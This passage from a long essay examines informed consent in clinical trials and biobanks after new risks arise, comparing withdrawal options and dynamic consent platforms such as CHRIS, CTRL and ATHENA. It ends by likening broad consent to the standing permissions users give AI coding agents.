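Wallace and colleagues excluded trials in which new safety information arose. Their review therefore covers what people decide about their data, and it can't show what the woman in the arthritis trial would do if she learned that her risk of bleeding had doubled.

There is little evidence on what people decide when they are asked again, and any figure has to be compared with the number who would leave anyway. CancerNetwork's *Radiation Use Correlates With Higher Retention Rates in Clinical Trials* reports that 9% of patients in 58 trials withdrew consent within two years. If a trial loses 9% of its participants in the two years after a warning, the warning may not have caused any of those withdrawals.

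In September 2007, researchers stopped injections in Phambili, a South African trial of an HIV vaccine, after a sister trial found that the vaccine didn't work and suggested that it might make some men more likely to catch HIV. The Phambili researchers told the 800 participants whether they had received the vaccine or a placebo, and continued to follow them. Of the 400 people who had been vaccinated, 88 left follow-up early, compared with 101 of the 400 on placebo. Learning that they had received the suspect vaccine doesn't seem to have made people more likely to leave.

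The final results of the Phambili HIV vaccine trial showed more infections in the vaccine group, so in 2013 the researchers tried to bring back all 695 participants who had been free of HIV at their last test (Moodie, Metch and colleagues, 2015, *Continued Follow-Up of Phambili Phase 2b Randomized HIV-1 Vaccine Trial Participants*). Staff phoned, visited homes, advertised on the radio and drove through neighbourhoods with loudspeakers, and 465 people (67%) returned. Of the 230 who didn't, staff couldn't reach 97, 77 had moved away, and 36 couldn't arrange a visit or missed it. Only 15 said they weren't interested.

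Of those who came back, 83% correctly remembered which injection they had received, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. So most still remembered the most important fact after about six years, although remembering it is not the same as understanding the risk. The injections were also over, so these people were deciding only whether to have a check-up and an HIV test, which is much easier to agree to than another dose.

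People may also assume there is a danger when nobody has warned them of one. In 2008 a monitoring board concluded that the stronger of two gels in an HIV prevention trial was unlikely to work. *One Teabag Is Better than Four* (Gafos, Mzimela and colleagues, 2011) records how women at one South African site reacted. At first, staff told them only that there was new information and that they should come to the clinic, and many assumed that the gel had harmed them. On the third day, staff began to explain the main point straight away.

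Some misunderstandings remained. A few women thought the weaker gel must work because the board had let that part of the trial continue. Of the 238 women who had to stop using the stronger gel, 185 (78%) completed their follow-up.

Hearing news about a trial from someone other than the researchers can damage participants' trust, even if the news is accurate. *Towards a Science of Community Stakeholder Engagement in Biomedical HIV Prevention Trials* quotes a former participant in an HIV vaccine trial in Canada who learned from the media that the trial had stopped and that the vaccine might have increased the risk of infection. The participant felt some hostility, believing that somebody must have known at least a week earlier.

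Unlike these people, participants in CARET, a large trial of vitamins to prevent lung cancer, had to decide whether to keep taking something that might be harming them. CancerNetwork's *The CARET and the Stick* reports that about six in 1,000 people on the vitamins had developed lung cancer, compared with five in 1,000 on placebo. The researchers notified everyone and told them they could stop taking the pills. There are few reliable counts of how many people stop after such a notice, and as with the Women's Health Initiative letters, there is rarely an unwarned group for comparison.

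The case of the HIV drug dolutegravir suggests that people act on a risk when it concerns them personally and they have an alternative. In 2018 a safety alert linked the drug to birth defects if women became pregnant while taking it. *Patient experiences of switching from Efavirenz- to Dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy*, a study of ordinary care in Uganda, found that some women who weren't using contraception chose to stop taking dolutegravir, and one described going back to her old drugs. An older man with the same prescription had no such reason to switch, and an average rate of agreement would not show this difference.

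### What leaving can undo

Someone who stops taking a drug can stay in the trial. After the dolutegravir alert, researchers testing the drug in children and teenagers advised girls who wanted to become pregnant to switch to another treatment, according to *ODYSSEY clinical trial design*.

*Standardising management of consent withdrawal and other clinical trial participation changes* (Cragg, Clifton-Hadley and colleagues, 2025) sets out 17 principles for handling such changes. A participant might, for instance, give up clinic visits but let researchers follow her through her medical records. If she thinks the choice is all or nothing, she may stay because she doesn't want to let the researchers down.

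Cragg and colleagues also make a more debatable proposal. If a participant stops one part of a trial, researchers may presume that she still consents to other parts that require little of her, until she says otherwise. They could keep using her blood samples, for example, if she said she wanted to stop but didn't mention the samples. This opt-out rule has the same weakness as the one in HUNT 2, because she may not know there is anything to object to. Cragg and colleagues want researchers to apply it openly and cautiously, but asking her about the samples would be safer.

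Some effects on the body continue after a person leaves a study. Patients have to come off certain drugs gradually, such as long-term steroids, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. An implant stays in place unless a surgeon removes it, and the surgery has its own risks. Nobody can reverse a vaccination. By the end of the Phambili recall study, 82 of the vaccinated participants had caught HIV, compared with 54 on placebo, though almost all of the follow-up time came after the injections stopped.

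Leaving a study can also end the checks that would catch a late harm. Under the protocol for a stomach cancer trial, *Efficacy and safety of Shenqi Fuwei granule combined with perioperative regimen*, patients who stop treatment because of side effects get at least 28 more days of safety follow-up. If patients withdraw consent and have no side effects at the time, the researchers only record whether they survive. Participants who leave because of a new risk may need the safety checks most.

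Participants can withdraw their data more easily than a dose they have already received, but there are limits. The protocol *Understanding the variation of modern endoscopic ultrasound use* requires researchers to tell participants that data collected before they withdraw can't be erased and may still be used in the final analysis. Another protocol, *Comparative analgesic efficacy of superficial parasternal intercostal plane block*, lets participants withdraw permission for further use of their data. Neither approach can remove a participant's data from published results.

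A person who wants to leave a biobank may be unable to withdraw her samples because researchers have used them up or sent them elsewhere. If the samples have been made anonymous to protect her privacy, the biobank may also be unable to tell which ones are hers to withdraw.

Biobanks can offer several levels of withdrawal. UK Biobank, which recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010, set out three:

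| Level | Contact with the participant | New information from health records | Existing data and samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Researchers can still use them |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Researchers can still use them |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | No new research, and the biobank destroys the samples it can trace |

The levels help people who are tired of letters but happy for the research to continue. They also make people less likely to give up more than they meant to. HUNT promised to destroy the samples of people who withdrew in 2002. Most of them later gave new blood, but it couldn't replace samples from the 1990s for research into how blood changes before people fall ill. A phone call to check what each person wanted might have saved many of the older samples.

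## How dynamic consent platforms work

UK Biobank's levels of withdrawal let people leave part of a study and stay in the rest. Dynamic consent platforms offer similar choices from the start, and participants can change their answers without leaving the study.

### Why biobanks wanted something new

A biobank can't describe its future studies when someone enrols. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) argue that the usual solutions were poor. Re-consent for every new project was slow and costly. Under broad consent, someone who disliked one project often had to accept it or leave the biobank.

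The term "dynamic consent" came from EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation), a 2008 project that worked with three Oxford biobanks. Researchers in northern Italy had been developing a similar idea since the early 2000s, partly because Italy's 2003 privacy code required specific consent, and renewed consent for new studies. As Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) recount in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, the Italian team wanted to follow thousands of people for many years and thought repeated re-consent would be too expensive and burdensome. They built the consent around an online platform instead.

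Dynamic consent can include broad consent. In Kaye and colleagues' proposal, a participant could use the platform to give broad consent, ask not to receive updates for a while, and become more involved later if she wants to.

### The parts of a platform

A platform has to verify who is answering, since anyone who got into someone's account could change what happens to that person's DNA. Participants in CHRIS, the Italian study, log in with a username and password. To change their consent, they also need a one-time code sent by email or text message, according to *The dynamic consent of the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol* (Biasiotto, Pramstaller and Mascalzoni, 2021).

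The platform also has to explain the study. CHRIS staff used to do this aloud, which took about 20 minutes per person. After six months they switched to a film, which cut their own part to about five minutes. People then asked fewer and more specific questions, which staff took as a sign that they understood the study better, although people may also be less inclined to question a film.

Participants then answer several separate questions. The designers of CTRL (short for "control"), a platform for an Australian genomic medicine research programme, considered letting people choose which kinds of research each kind of organisation could do. With four kinds of organisation and five kinds of research, that would mean 20 decisions. *‘CTRL’* (Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021) explains that the designers chose to ask about organisations and research separately, which would take only nine. The drawback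 is that a participant can't let companies study cancer while reserving psychiatric research for universities.

The platform stores the answers in a form that other software can read. CTRL bases its data-sharing questions on an international set of codes for what researchers may do with data. The codes were meant for whole datasets, and CTRL tests whether they also work for individuals.

The platform keeps a dated log of each participant's answers, so changing an answer adds a new entry without erasing the old one. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) describes ATHENA, a research programme in Queensland where participants get a copy of what they signed and not even administrators can edit their consent responses. These records help both sides if they later disagree about what a participant allowed. The software can also use the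 stored answers to find people who are open to a new study and message only them.

The platform has to connect to the laboratory and the data store, or researchers could go on using a participant's sample after she changed her answer on the website. Kaye and colleagues describe an ambitious solution that uses encryption to bind the data to a "sticky policy", a machine-readable statement of the participant's preferences that travels with the data to other institutions. They also propose a form of encryption that lets researchers run calculations without decrypting the data. This matters because anyone who can decrypt the data can probably copy them without the policy.

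CTRL has a simpler link to the study's database. It copies the most urgent answers directly into the database, which keeps the full history, and emails staff a daily report of changes, so some changes still depend on staff reading that report and acting on it.

### One participant's record

Suppose a woman gives blood to a biobank that asks separately whether universities and companies may use it. She agrees only to university use. Two years later she learns that a company is studying her sister's disease, so she allows commercial use too. Then a larger firm buys the company, and she changes her mind again.

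| Date | What happens | Universities | Companies | What the biobank does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | She enrols | Yes | No | Saves version 1 of her choices |
| 10 June 2024 | A university and a company request data | Yes | No | Sends her data to the university only |
| 2 May 2026 | She allows commercial use | Yes | Yes | Saves version 2 |
| 15 July 2026 | The company asks again | Yes | Yes | Sends her data to the company |
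| 9 November 2026 | She refuses commercial use | Yes | No | Saves version 3 and stops new releases to companies |

The July release was proper because version 2 allowed it. To prove that later, the biobank needs to record which version each release relied on.

The company still has its copy. Haas and colleagues note that research protocols have long treated shared data as impossible to retrieve, and that there has been little discussion of whether this fits dynamic consent. The biobank could require the company by contract to delete data, but would have to trust it to comply.

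The biobank would have more control if the company analysed the data on the biobank's own system instead of downloading them. The biobank could then leave her out of every later analysis. Haas and colleagues think such systems suit dynamic consent well, but warn that a changing dataset can make findings less reliable. If only four people in the database have a rare genetic variant and one of them withdraws, the database loses a quarter of its evidence about that variant.

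Her remaining blood is still in the biobank's freezer, so it is easier to protect, as long as the laboratory's records show the change. A good platform would explain all this before she says yes to companies, while she can still prevent the release.

### What silence means

Many people won't answer every message, so a platform needs a default for those who don't. In the Detroit exercise, counting silence as no kept 42% of participants, while counting it as yes would have kept 95%.

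This is why the default matters so much ethically. If silence counts as yes, even a platform with dozens of detailed choices may work much like broad consent for most users. Treating silence as no protects people who never saw the message, but loses willing people who didn't get round to replying.

On CTRL, participants can answer "not sure" to questions about sharing their data, which the platform treats as a no. But they usually sign a paper form first, giving broad consent to future research, and registering on CTRL is optional. Oddly, this means that data from someone who registers and can't decide isn't shared, but data from someone who never registers apparently can be. *A GDPR-Compliant Dynamic Consent Mobile Application* describes another platform added to an older arrangement, a diabetes registry in which patients had one chance to opt out.

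The law can also set the default for consent. ATHENA's COVID-19 study linked hospital and administrative records without consent, as Queensland's public health law allowed, and asked for patients' consent only to add their family doctors' records, according to *Participant characteristics and reasons for non-consent to health information linkage for research*. International guidance may also change, as the World Medical Association is revising the Declaration of Taipei, its ethical guidance on health databases and biobanks. The programme for its *Fourth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration* (2026) includes a session on consent, opt-outs and the EU's plans for sharing health data.

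Letting each participant choose her own default might be fairer. She could ask a biobank to include her in university studies unless she objects, and to leave her out of commercial ones unless she agrees. If she didn't reply, the biobank would at least be following a rule she had chosen, although she might need an occasional reminder of what it was.

### CHRIS in South Tyrol

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. By 2018 it had enrolled 13,393 adults in the Val Venosta, an Alpine valley. Researchers collect blood, urine and genetic data, draw up family trees, and ask about sensitive matters such as drug use and mental health. Participants agreed to let the biobank keep their data and samples for 30 years.

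The original consent had 13 items. People had to agree to seven of them to take part, and in another they chose how to receive their medical reports. They could answer the other five freely and change those answers later. The table shows the answers to four of these five.

| Choice | Answers at enrolment |
|---|---|
| Share coded data with research partners under contract | 99.7% yes |
| Share coded data through scientific databases | 98.6% yes |
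| Be contacted with information or about further studies | 99.7% yes |
| After death or loss of capacity | 86.4% keep using data and samples, 8.7% anonymise them, 4.9% destroy them |

The fifth choice was whether to learn about individual research results, and participants could, for example, choose to hear only about findings that could help their own health. None of the questions distinguished between universities and companies, so the woman in the example couldn't have made her choice in CHRIS. CHRIS also asked people what should happen after their death. In Detroit, the ethics committee had to decide that for participants who had already died.

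Participants in CHRIS, which is run by the institute Eurac Research, control how far they take part, but they don't choose which studies go ahead. An access committee assesses each project's scientific merit and whether it fits the consent, and an ethics board must also approve the project. The researchers then sign a contract and receive only coded data. Participants can see which projects use their data on their personal page, MyCHRIS. If a project falls outside the consent, Eurac Research contacts them again.

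The ethics board decides how to ask. Biasiotto and colleagues set out the rules, which amount to this:

| New study | How participants hear of it | If they don't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Already described to participants | General news on MyCHRIS, the website or in newsletters | Included |
| Described, but in too little detail | A specific message | Included |
| A specific project that nobody foresaw | A specific message | Left out |
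| Beyond the original aims and needing new data or samples | A new consent form | Left out |

It makes sense for silence to count for less as a study moves further from what people agreed to. It is hard to tell a project that was described in too little detail from one that nobody foresaw. Reasonable boards could disagree about which a project is, and a different decision would reverse the outcome for everyone who didn't reply.

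Between 2011 and 2018, only 22 participants, or about one in 600, changed any of their choices. The most common change concerned being told about health findings (14 cases), while nine concerned data sharing. The median change came 18 days after enrolment, which looks more like second thoughts about the original decision than a reaction to something the study had done. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as the study grows and shares more data. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, which examined an Australian genetic screening project, found that choices were stable but that people sometimes reviewed them, especially if prompted.

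The platform made it easier to start new research quickly. In 2020, when the local community asked for a study of COVID-19, the researchers contacted participants by email or post and took consent for the survey entirely online. About a third of CHRIS members (4,518) joined, along with 1,230 people who lived with them.

But CHRIS still needed re-consent when follow-up visits began in 2019, because the researchers wanted access to medical records and permission to grow long-lasting cell lines from participants' samples. Returning participants received a new brochure and signed a new dynamic consent at the study centre.

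The pandemic interrupted these visits, which resumed in late 2021 and should continue until 2027. Lundin, Melotti and colleagues (2025) report in *Cohort Profile* that of the 3,832 people who had joined by 2013, about 67% returned, 21% refused or didn't respond, 8% were lost to follow-up and 4% had died. Although nearly everyone in CHRIS had agreed to further contact, more than 1,000 of these early participants didn't return. They presumably never answered the new questions about medical records and cell lines, and the researchers can't treat their original consent as an answer.

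Participants who don't want to use MyCHRIS can make changes by sending a signed letter and a copy of an identity document. They can hear about new studies by phone or post. These alternatives matter in a study whose oldest participant was 94 at enrolment.

### How CTRL and ATHENA differ

CTRL helps patients having genetic tests for rare diseases or cancer to manage what happens to their results and data. ATHENA mainly recruits people for research. It aims to ask more than a million patients for access to their health records and for permission to contact them about studies.

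| | CHRIS | CTRL | ATHENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people join | At the study centre | Usually online, after signing a paper form | By phone and email in the test, with hospital sign-up planned |
| Main choices | Sharing, contact, results, use after death | Results, types of organisation and research | Access to records, contact, each new study |
| Identity check | Password and one-time code | Study number and password | Emailed login, with official ID and two-factor checks planned |
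| No clear answer | Depends on the ethics board's decision | "Not sure" means no | Study team doesn't get contact details |

ATHENA has fewer choices than CTRL, but they are broad, because people decide whether to open all their health records to unspecified future research. They still have to agree separately before a study team can contact them. In a test of the platform, 44 people logged on, 25 agreed to hear from a study of long COVID, and nobody actively refused, so the other 19 were left out by default. Evaluations of both platforms are still small, but *Evaluation of CTRL* found that people make different choices when they have the option.

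### A new use and a new risk

When researchers propose a new use, the biobank can wait for participants' answers before it releases anything. If the platform works properly, a participant who says no keeps all her data out of the study.

A new risk often concerns data that have already left the institution that collected them. In April 2026, health data on half a million UK Biobank participants appeared for sale on a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. In November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that UK Biobank would reopen access in phases, vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly, and look more actively for violations.

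With a dynamic consent platform, a biobank could tell participants about such a leak within hours and let them block further releases. It could also use the platform's log to identify which institutions had received the data, which might help investigators find the source. But participants who withdrew consent couldn't remove the copies already for sale.

The platform might not detect the leak either. Kaye and colleagues say that tracking data across studies can give early warning of security breaches, but a system can track only the movements it records, so somebody may still have to spot the advertisement.

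The biobank then has to decide what to do with participants' existing consents. If the software keeps acting on them until people object, participants who haven't heard about the risk are treated as accepting it. For a serious risk, it would be safer to suspend the affected kind of sharing for everyone, including people who don't read their email, and restart it only after fixing the problem or getting new answers.

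A platform could speed up warnings in drug trials as well. Teare and colleagues describe a small Oxford study, SPRAINED, that linked dynamic consent software to a trial management system. With a similar link, the woman in the arthritis trial could learn of the doubled bleeding risk on the day the ethics committee approved the warning, without waiting for her next visit. But if she pressed a button to leave the trial, she would still have the pills at home, so someone from the clinic would need to phone to make sure she had stopped taking them.

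## Whether dynamic consent serves participants better

A dynamic consent platform can work as designed without helping participants, who may understand the research no better than before or never log in again. Researchers have started to evaluate whether these platforms help, but most of the studies are small and few include a comparison group.

### Understanding and satisfaction

The pilot of CTRL, the Australian platform, was one of the first evaluations in a real study. It involved 600 people whose genomes researchers were sequencing to find the cause of a heart condition. Staff offered CTRL as an optional extra, to some people at enrolment and to others later by email. According to *Evaluation of CTRL*, 91 people (15%) registered. The researchers surveyed users and non-users about their satisfaction, trust, regret and knowledge of genetic testing, and found no significant differences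 between the two groups.

This isn't good evidence that CTRL had no effect, because the sample was small and many people didn't complete the surveys. People also chose whether to register, so users and non-users may have differed from the start.

The ATHENA test had no comparison group. Xiong and colleagues randomly picked 99 people from 615 who had agreed to further contact, and reached 67 of them by phone. Only 17 filled in the survey about the platform. Of these, 13 said their overall experience was good and 12 liked being able to make choices. These 17 were probably among the keenest participants, since they had agreed to be contacted, answered the phone, logged on and completed a survey.

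The best evidence on understanding comes from a randomised pilot trial reported in *Preparing patients for genomic testing in the era of precision oncology* (Hersch, Butow and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 120 people with advanced cancer who had just joined a research programme that analyses the genes of tumours. Some got access to a dynamic consent platform with layered information and answers to common questions, and the rest got nothing extra. Of the platform users who completed the survey, 94% said they had learned something new, and 94% would recommend the platform. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in knowledge, in how torn they felt about the decision, or in the quality of their consent.

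So people can like a platform and feel that they have learned from it without doing measurably better than people who never saw it. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful improvement. If about 45 people answered in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a website. The patients had also already consented, and the researchers asked them to imagine using the platform for a future decision, so it might help more before a real decision.

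Reviews of the research don't add much certainty. *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (Lay, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) screened 1,611 papers and found 12 that reported participants' or researchers' experiences. It lists 31 benefits and 8 challenges, but most of the 12 papers are qualitative, so the list mainly records what people said about it. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, which covers digital consent more widely, found too few suitable studies to combine their results statistically.

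### Staying in the study and changing choices

Supporters expect people to stay longer in a study that keeps them informed and lets them adjust their choices. None of these evaluations tested this against a control group, and Lay and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure the effect on retention. About two-thirds of the early participants in CHRIS came back for a second visit, but the study had no similar group without the platform. A large study could test the effect by giving the platform to a random half of its members and counting how many in each half remained after five years.

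The data on how often people change their choices are better, though they also lack a control group, because people without a dynamic consent platform usually have no such choices to change. The most detailed figures come from an Australian project that tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition.

| Study | People who had made choices | People who changed one | Period |
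|---|---|---|---|
| CHRIS | 13,393 | 22 (0.2%) | 2011–2018 |
| CTRL heart study | 91 | 0 | March 2020–July 2022 |
| Couples' screening project | 4,081 | 272 (6.7%) | About three years |

The 6.7% overstates how many people came back to reconsider. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reports that about 61% of the changes came within an hour of a person's first answers, when many people were probably still filling in the page. Later changes often followed a prompt. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people changed their answers, and 43 did so after an email warning that their choices would soon become final.

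News of data breaches elsewhere had almost no effect on participants' choices. Nobody seems to have responded when a telecommunications company announced a large breach in September 2022. After a breach at a health insurer the following month, one person changed five answers, all towards less sharing. Neither breach involved the project's own data, so participants may reasonably have seen no connection.

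Most participants in RUDY, a British study of rare diseases that uses dynamic consent, haven't updated their choices either. Teare and colleagues suggest that these participants may be satisfied with their original decisions or not motivated enough to revisit them. In the CTRL pilot, some people probably weren't paying much attention. The researchers emailed 50 users who had asked to know whenever their data were shared, and none logged back in. Only one user ever opened the news page.

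An option can be worth having even if few people use it. For example, the right to leave a drug trial matters to participants who stay to the end. This is a reason to give people an easy way to change their minds, but that could be a phone number rather than a dynamic consent system.

### Consent fatigue

People who are asked for consent too often may stop reading the requests or stop answering them. In a 2013 paper comparing broad and dynamic consent, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg predicted that platforms would ask people to re-consent "both for trivial and essential reasons, and often the former". They also expected that some people would feel they didn't know enough to decide because the research was complex, which could put them off taking part.

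Teare and colleagues reply that the software is more flexible than critics think. A platform can group minor preferences together for a quick answer and require attention only for important decisions, such as whether to have one's genome sequenced. Lay and colleagues note that letting people give broad consent on the platform is another remedy.

The reply shows convincingly what a platform could do, but the biobank would still have to use it with restraint. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, which discusses a project on athletes' genes, warns that consent is no longer valid once it becomes routine. The repeated forms in the hepatitis trials suggest that this can happen easily.

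The CTRL researchers reported no consent fatigue, since over 90% of users completed all the questions and nobody asked for less contact. But they deliberately contacted users rarely, so the pilot couldn't show how people would react to monthly messages. The people most likely to find such messages tiresome may also have been among the 85% who never registered.

### People without digital access

A website is of little use to someone who has no internet connection or finds websites confusing. Studies usually address this by offering alternatives. CHRIS accepts changes by letter, and ATHENA plans to offer paper forms. These alternatives keep people in the study, but a participant who has to post a letter will probably change her choices less readily than one who can click a button.

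*Evaluation of CTRL* found no significant difference in education between people who registered and people who didn't, and concludes that its results don't support the worry about a digital divide. However, its test put everyone with a degree or a trade certificate into one category. Among those who gave their education, 24% of users had a postgraduate degree, compared with 14% of non-users. This gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason for caution about the conclusion. The researchers also had no reliable data on ethnicity, and everyone in the comparison had already joined a genetic study.

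The couples' screening project can't settle the question either, because its participants were generally comfortable with technology.

### Cost

A dynamic consent platform costs money to build and secure, and staff have to keep it up to date for as long as the study lasts. Most respondents to a survey in Latvia preferred to consent to each study separately, but *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia* notes that biobanks' budgets limit their ability to introduce dynamic consent.

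A working group on brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, considered dynamic consent and decided against recommending it widely. According to *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, the group found the evidence of benefit too weak and worried about the expense and unpredictable withdrawals. It also predicted that researchers would avoid cells that came with dynamic consent, in which case the cells of donors who asked for more say might go unused.

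In Eurac Research's *Things to know before participating in a medical study*, Deborah Mascalzoni, who helped develop the CHRIS model, answers that the investment is a bet on participants' trust that pays off over time. CHRIS recruited quickly for its COVID-19 study, which gives this some support. Xiong and colleagues also cite an independent economic report that found ATHENA financially sustainable, but ATHENA recruits across a whole state, and a single biobank might not save as much. None of these evaluations compared the full cost of a platform with that of broad consent and a regular newsletter.

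### Individual choice and collective oversight

Steinsbekk and colleagues also feared that dynamic consent would shift the ethical review of research to individuals. Some harms affect whole groups. Eurac Research gives the example of an insurer that learns from a biobank that schizophrenia is unusually common in one region and reduces cover for everyone there. If one resident withdrew her data, the insurer could still draw the same conclusion from her neighbours' data, but an access committee could refuse the insurer's request.

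Defenders can point out that dynamic consent doesn't replace committee review. In CHRIS, an access committee and an ethics board both review projects, whatever participants have chosen. That answers the objection as long as the committees don't become more lenient because participants can always say no.

Bruns and Winkler (2024) argue in *Medical research with human samples and health data* that if the problem with broad consent is that people don't know which studies use their data, the biobank can tell them without repeatedly asking for consent. They add that extra choices meant to give people more control don't necessarily make them more autonomous, because some choices are random or ill-considered. They also doubt that researchers should act on every such choice, since some may be morally objectionable.

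The point about information is good and fits the CTRL pilot, where 64% of users wanted to be told each time researchers shared their data but nobody changed an answer. The point about poor choices is weaker. Researchers let people refuse to join a drug trial for a bad reason or for none, and it is hard to see why refusing to share genetic data should need a better reason.

### Broad consent and meta consent

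The main alternative to dynamic consent is broad consent with strong governance, in which a committee vets each project, the biobank publishes the approved projects, and anyone can withdraw. This protects people who never read their messages. Its weakness is that participants disagree about certain uses. In the CTRL pilot, 82% would share data with universities but only 45% with companies. In the couples' screening project, the figures were 78% and 34%.

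When participants can consent to each use of their data separately, people who object to some uses can still take part in a study. In the screening project, 22 couples contacted staff with questions about their data. Those who went on to make choices said yes to only 26% of the consent questions, compared with 66% for everyone who answered, but they still took part in the screening.

Broad consent can also create legal problems for a biobank. Budin-Ljøsne, Teare, Kaye and colleagues (2017), who defend dynamic consent, cite the biobank LifeGene. Sweden's data regulator temporarily suspended LifeGene after it had recruited many people, because its broad consent didn't describe the research well enough to meet forthcoming rules.

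Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed **meta consent**, which lets people choose in advance how they want to be asked. A participant might give broad consent for university studies, ask to decide each time about companies, and refuse any use of her mental health records. This suits people who want to be left alone as well as those who want to be consulted. But she has to sort future research into categories before she knows what it will involve, and the categories may become outdated, just as a consent form can.

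A consent model that offers choices also depends on people making them. In the screening project, only 23% of those who used the main website answered the optional questions about sharing, and the rest were covered by broad consent. This doesn't show that the rest preferred broad consent, because 91% of them had never opened the page. Another 86 people, most of whom had had technical trouble, saw the same questions while signing up on a different system, and 87% of them answered. The way options are presented also affects what people say they prefer in surveys. According to an older review that the same paper cites, Americans supported broad consent only when they were offered no other option.

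A biobank could ask a few questions at enrolment about the uses that divide people most, such as commercial research, and rely on broad consent and a committee for the rest. Latvian biobanks already let donors rule out certain uses. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* proposes adding regular news of planned and finished studies, with the option to withdraw from any one of them, and calls this "dynamic broad consent". Some supporters of dynamic consent already have something similar in mind. On the present evidence, this approach seems a better default than asking everyone about every study, because it still works for people who rarely log in.

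### An old consent and stored tissue

People who joined UK Biobank agreed to let it follow their medical records. Hospital laboratories still held tissue from some participants' biopsies. About 15 years later, UK Biobank asked the Human Tissue Authority, a British regulator, whether the original consent covered research on that tissue.

*The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regulator then observed that the consent form didn't mention tissue and that people shouldn't be surprised by how researchers use what they contributed. In UK Biobank's own survey, about half of respondents hadn't realised that their records might include tissue. The regulator concluded that further consent might be necessary. Re-consent cost about $48 per person in Detroit. At that rate, asking half a million people would cost about $24 million, though email would be cheaper.

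The researchers then held 12 focus groups with 94 participants. Even those who hadn't known about the tissue were happy for UK Biobank to use it and didn't want to be asked. "I signed up to give all the information they want and I don't care," one said. Others thought that repeated requests would bore people into agreeing. They saw decisions about research as UK Biobank's job and wanted evidence that it was doing that job properly. Thompson and colleagues conclude that participants' continuing relationship with UK Biobank matters more than the exact wording of the consent form, although they accept that some new kinds of research may need new consent.

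The focus groups are good evidence that many participants wouldn't mind, but much weaker evidence that hardly anyone would. If 2% of participants objected, or about 10,000 people, a random sample of 94 would have a 15% chance of including none of them. The 94 people in the focus groups weren't chosen at random. They had volunteered to discuss UK Biobank, 90 of them were white, and a UK Biobank staff member attended every session to answer questions. The paper has several authors who work for UK Biobank or have served on its ethics committee.

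The participants could imagine that some people might object. They mentioned tissue from miscarriages, and the scandal at Alder Hey, a Liverpool hospital that had kept children's organs without their parents' knowledge. A woman who had agreed to share her "medical records" might be distressed to learn that this included tissue from a miscarriage, even if most people wouldn't be.

The decision should take into account both the form's wording and what the typical participant expected. If a form clearly rules something out, the biobank should keep its promise, even if most participants wouldn't mind. This form was ambiguous, so it makes sense to consider what people thought they were agreeing to. But about half the survey respondents hadn't known the tissue might be there, so they can't have had it in mind when they signed.

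The tissue was already in storage, so UK Biobank could wait. It could write to everyone, explain what the laboratories hold, and give people several months to refuse before any research began. That would respect the majority's wish not to fill in another form and still let the others say no. But it would not be a new positive consent, so it would be enough only if the regulator accepted that the old consent or a legal exemption already covered the tissue.

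### The 2023 dispute over insurers

In November 2023, a newspaper reported that UK Biobank had shared data with insurance companies after repeatedly saying it wouldn't. According to Eurac Research, a later correction attributed the allegations to misunderstandings, but the report had already damaged trust. In an article that draws on an interview with Mascalzoni, Eurac Research claims that UK Biobank would have avoided the problem if it had used dynamic consent like that of CHRIS. Eurac Research runs CHRIS, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

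The claim that dynamic consent serves participants better is partly right. CHRIS now tells participants when a study involves a new partner and gives them time to withdraw. If UK Biobank had done the same, participants would have heard about insurers using their data from UK Biobank rather than from a newspaper, and those who disliked the idea could have refused before any release.

But this depends on someone at the biobank recognising that a project needs a specific message. The dispute was about whether UK Biobank had kept its promise about insurers, and staff who believed a project was within the rules might not have seen a need to send a message about it. The choices CHRIS offered at enrolment wouldn't have helped much, since none of them distinguished companies from universities, let alone insurers from other companies.

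Participants would also have had to read the message, and the CTRL pilot suggests many might not have. Dynamic consent could have made the dispute less likely and let worried participants opt out. But a clear published rule on which companies may have the data, and for what purposes, would probably have done more to prevent the dispute, and UK Biobank could have adopted one under broad consent.

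## How an AI agent's standing mandate goes out of date

Like a biobank donor who gives broad consent, someone who gives an AI agent a standing mandate can't know exactly what she is agreeing to, because the agent hasn't chosen its actions yet. The mandate may suit her well when she gives it and badly a year later, and she may not notice.

### From single approvals to unattended agents

The most cautious arrangement is for the user to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this as the default for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Each approval covered one action about to happen, so it had little time to go out of date.

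Many people loosen this arrangement by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a rule that lets the agent use a tool freely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

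The user can also let software approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an auto mode in which a second AI model reviews those actions in the user's place.

A principal can limit a mandate by tool, money, time or number of uses. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode. A trading agent might have a maximum order size. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* mentions a setting that ends an agent's recurring task after a chosen number of runs. An expiry date or a limit on runs ends the mandate even if everybody has forgotten about it. But the principal has to choose the limit in advance, so the mandate may stop suiting her long before it ends.

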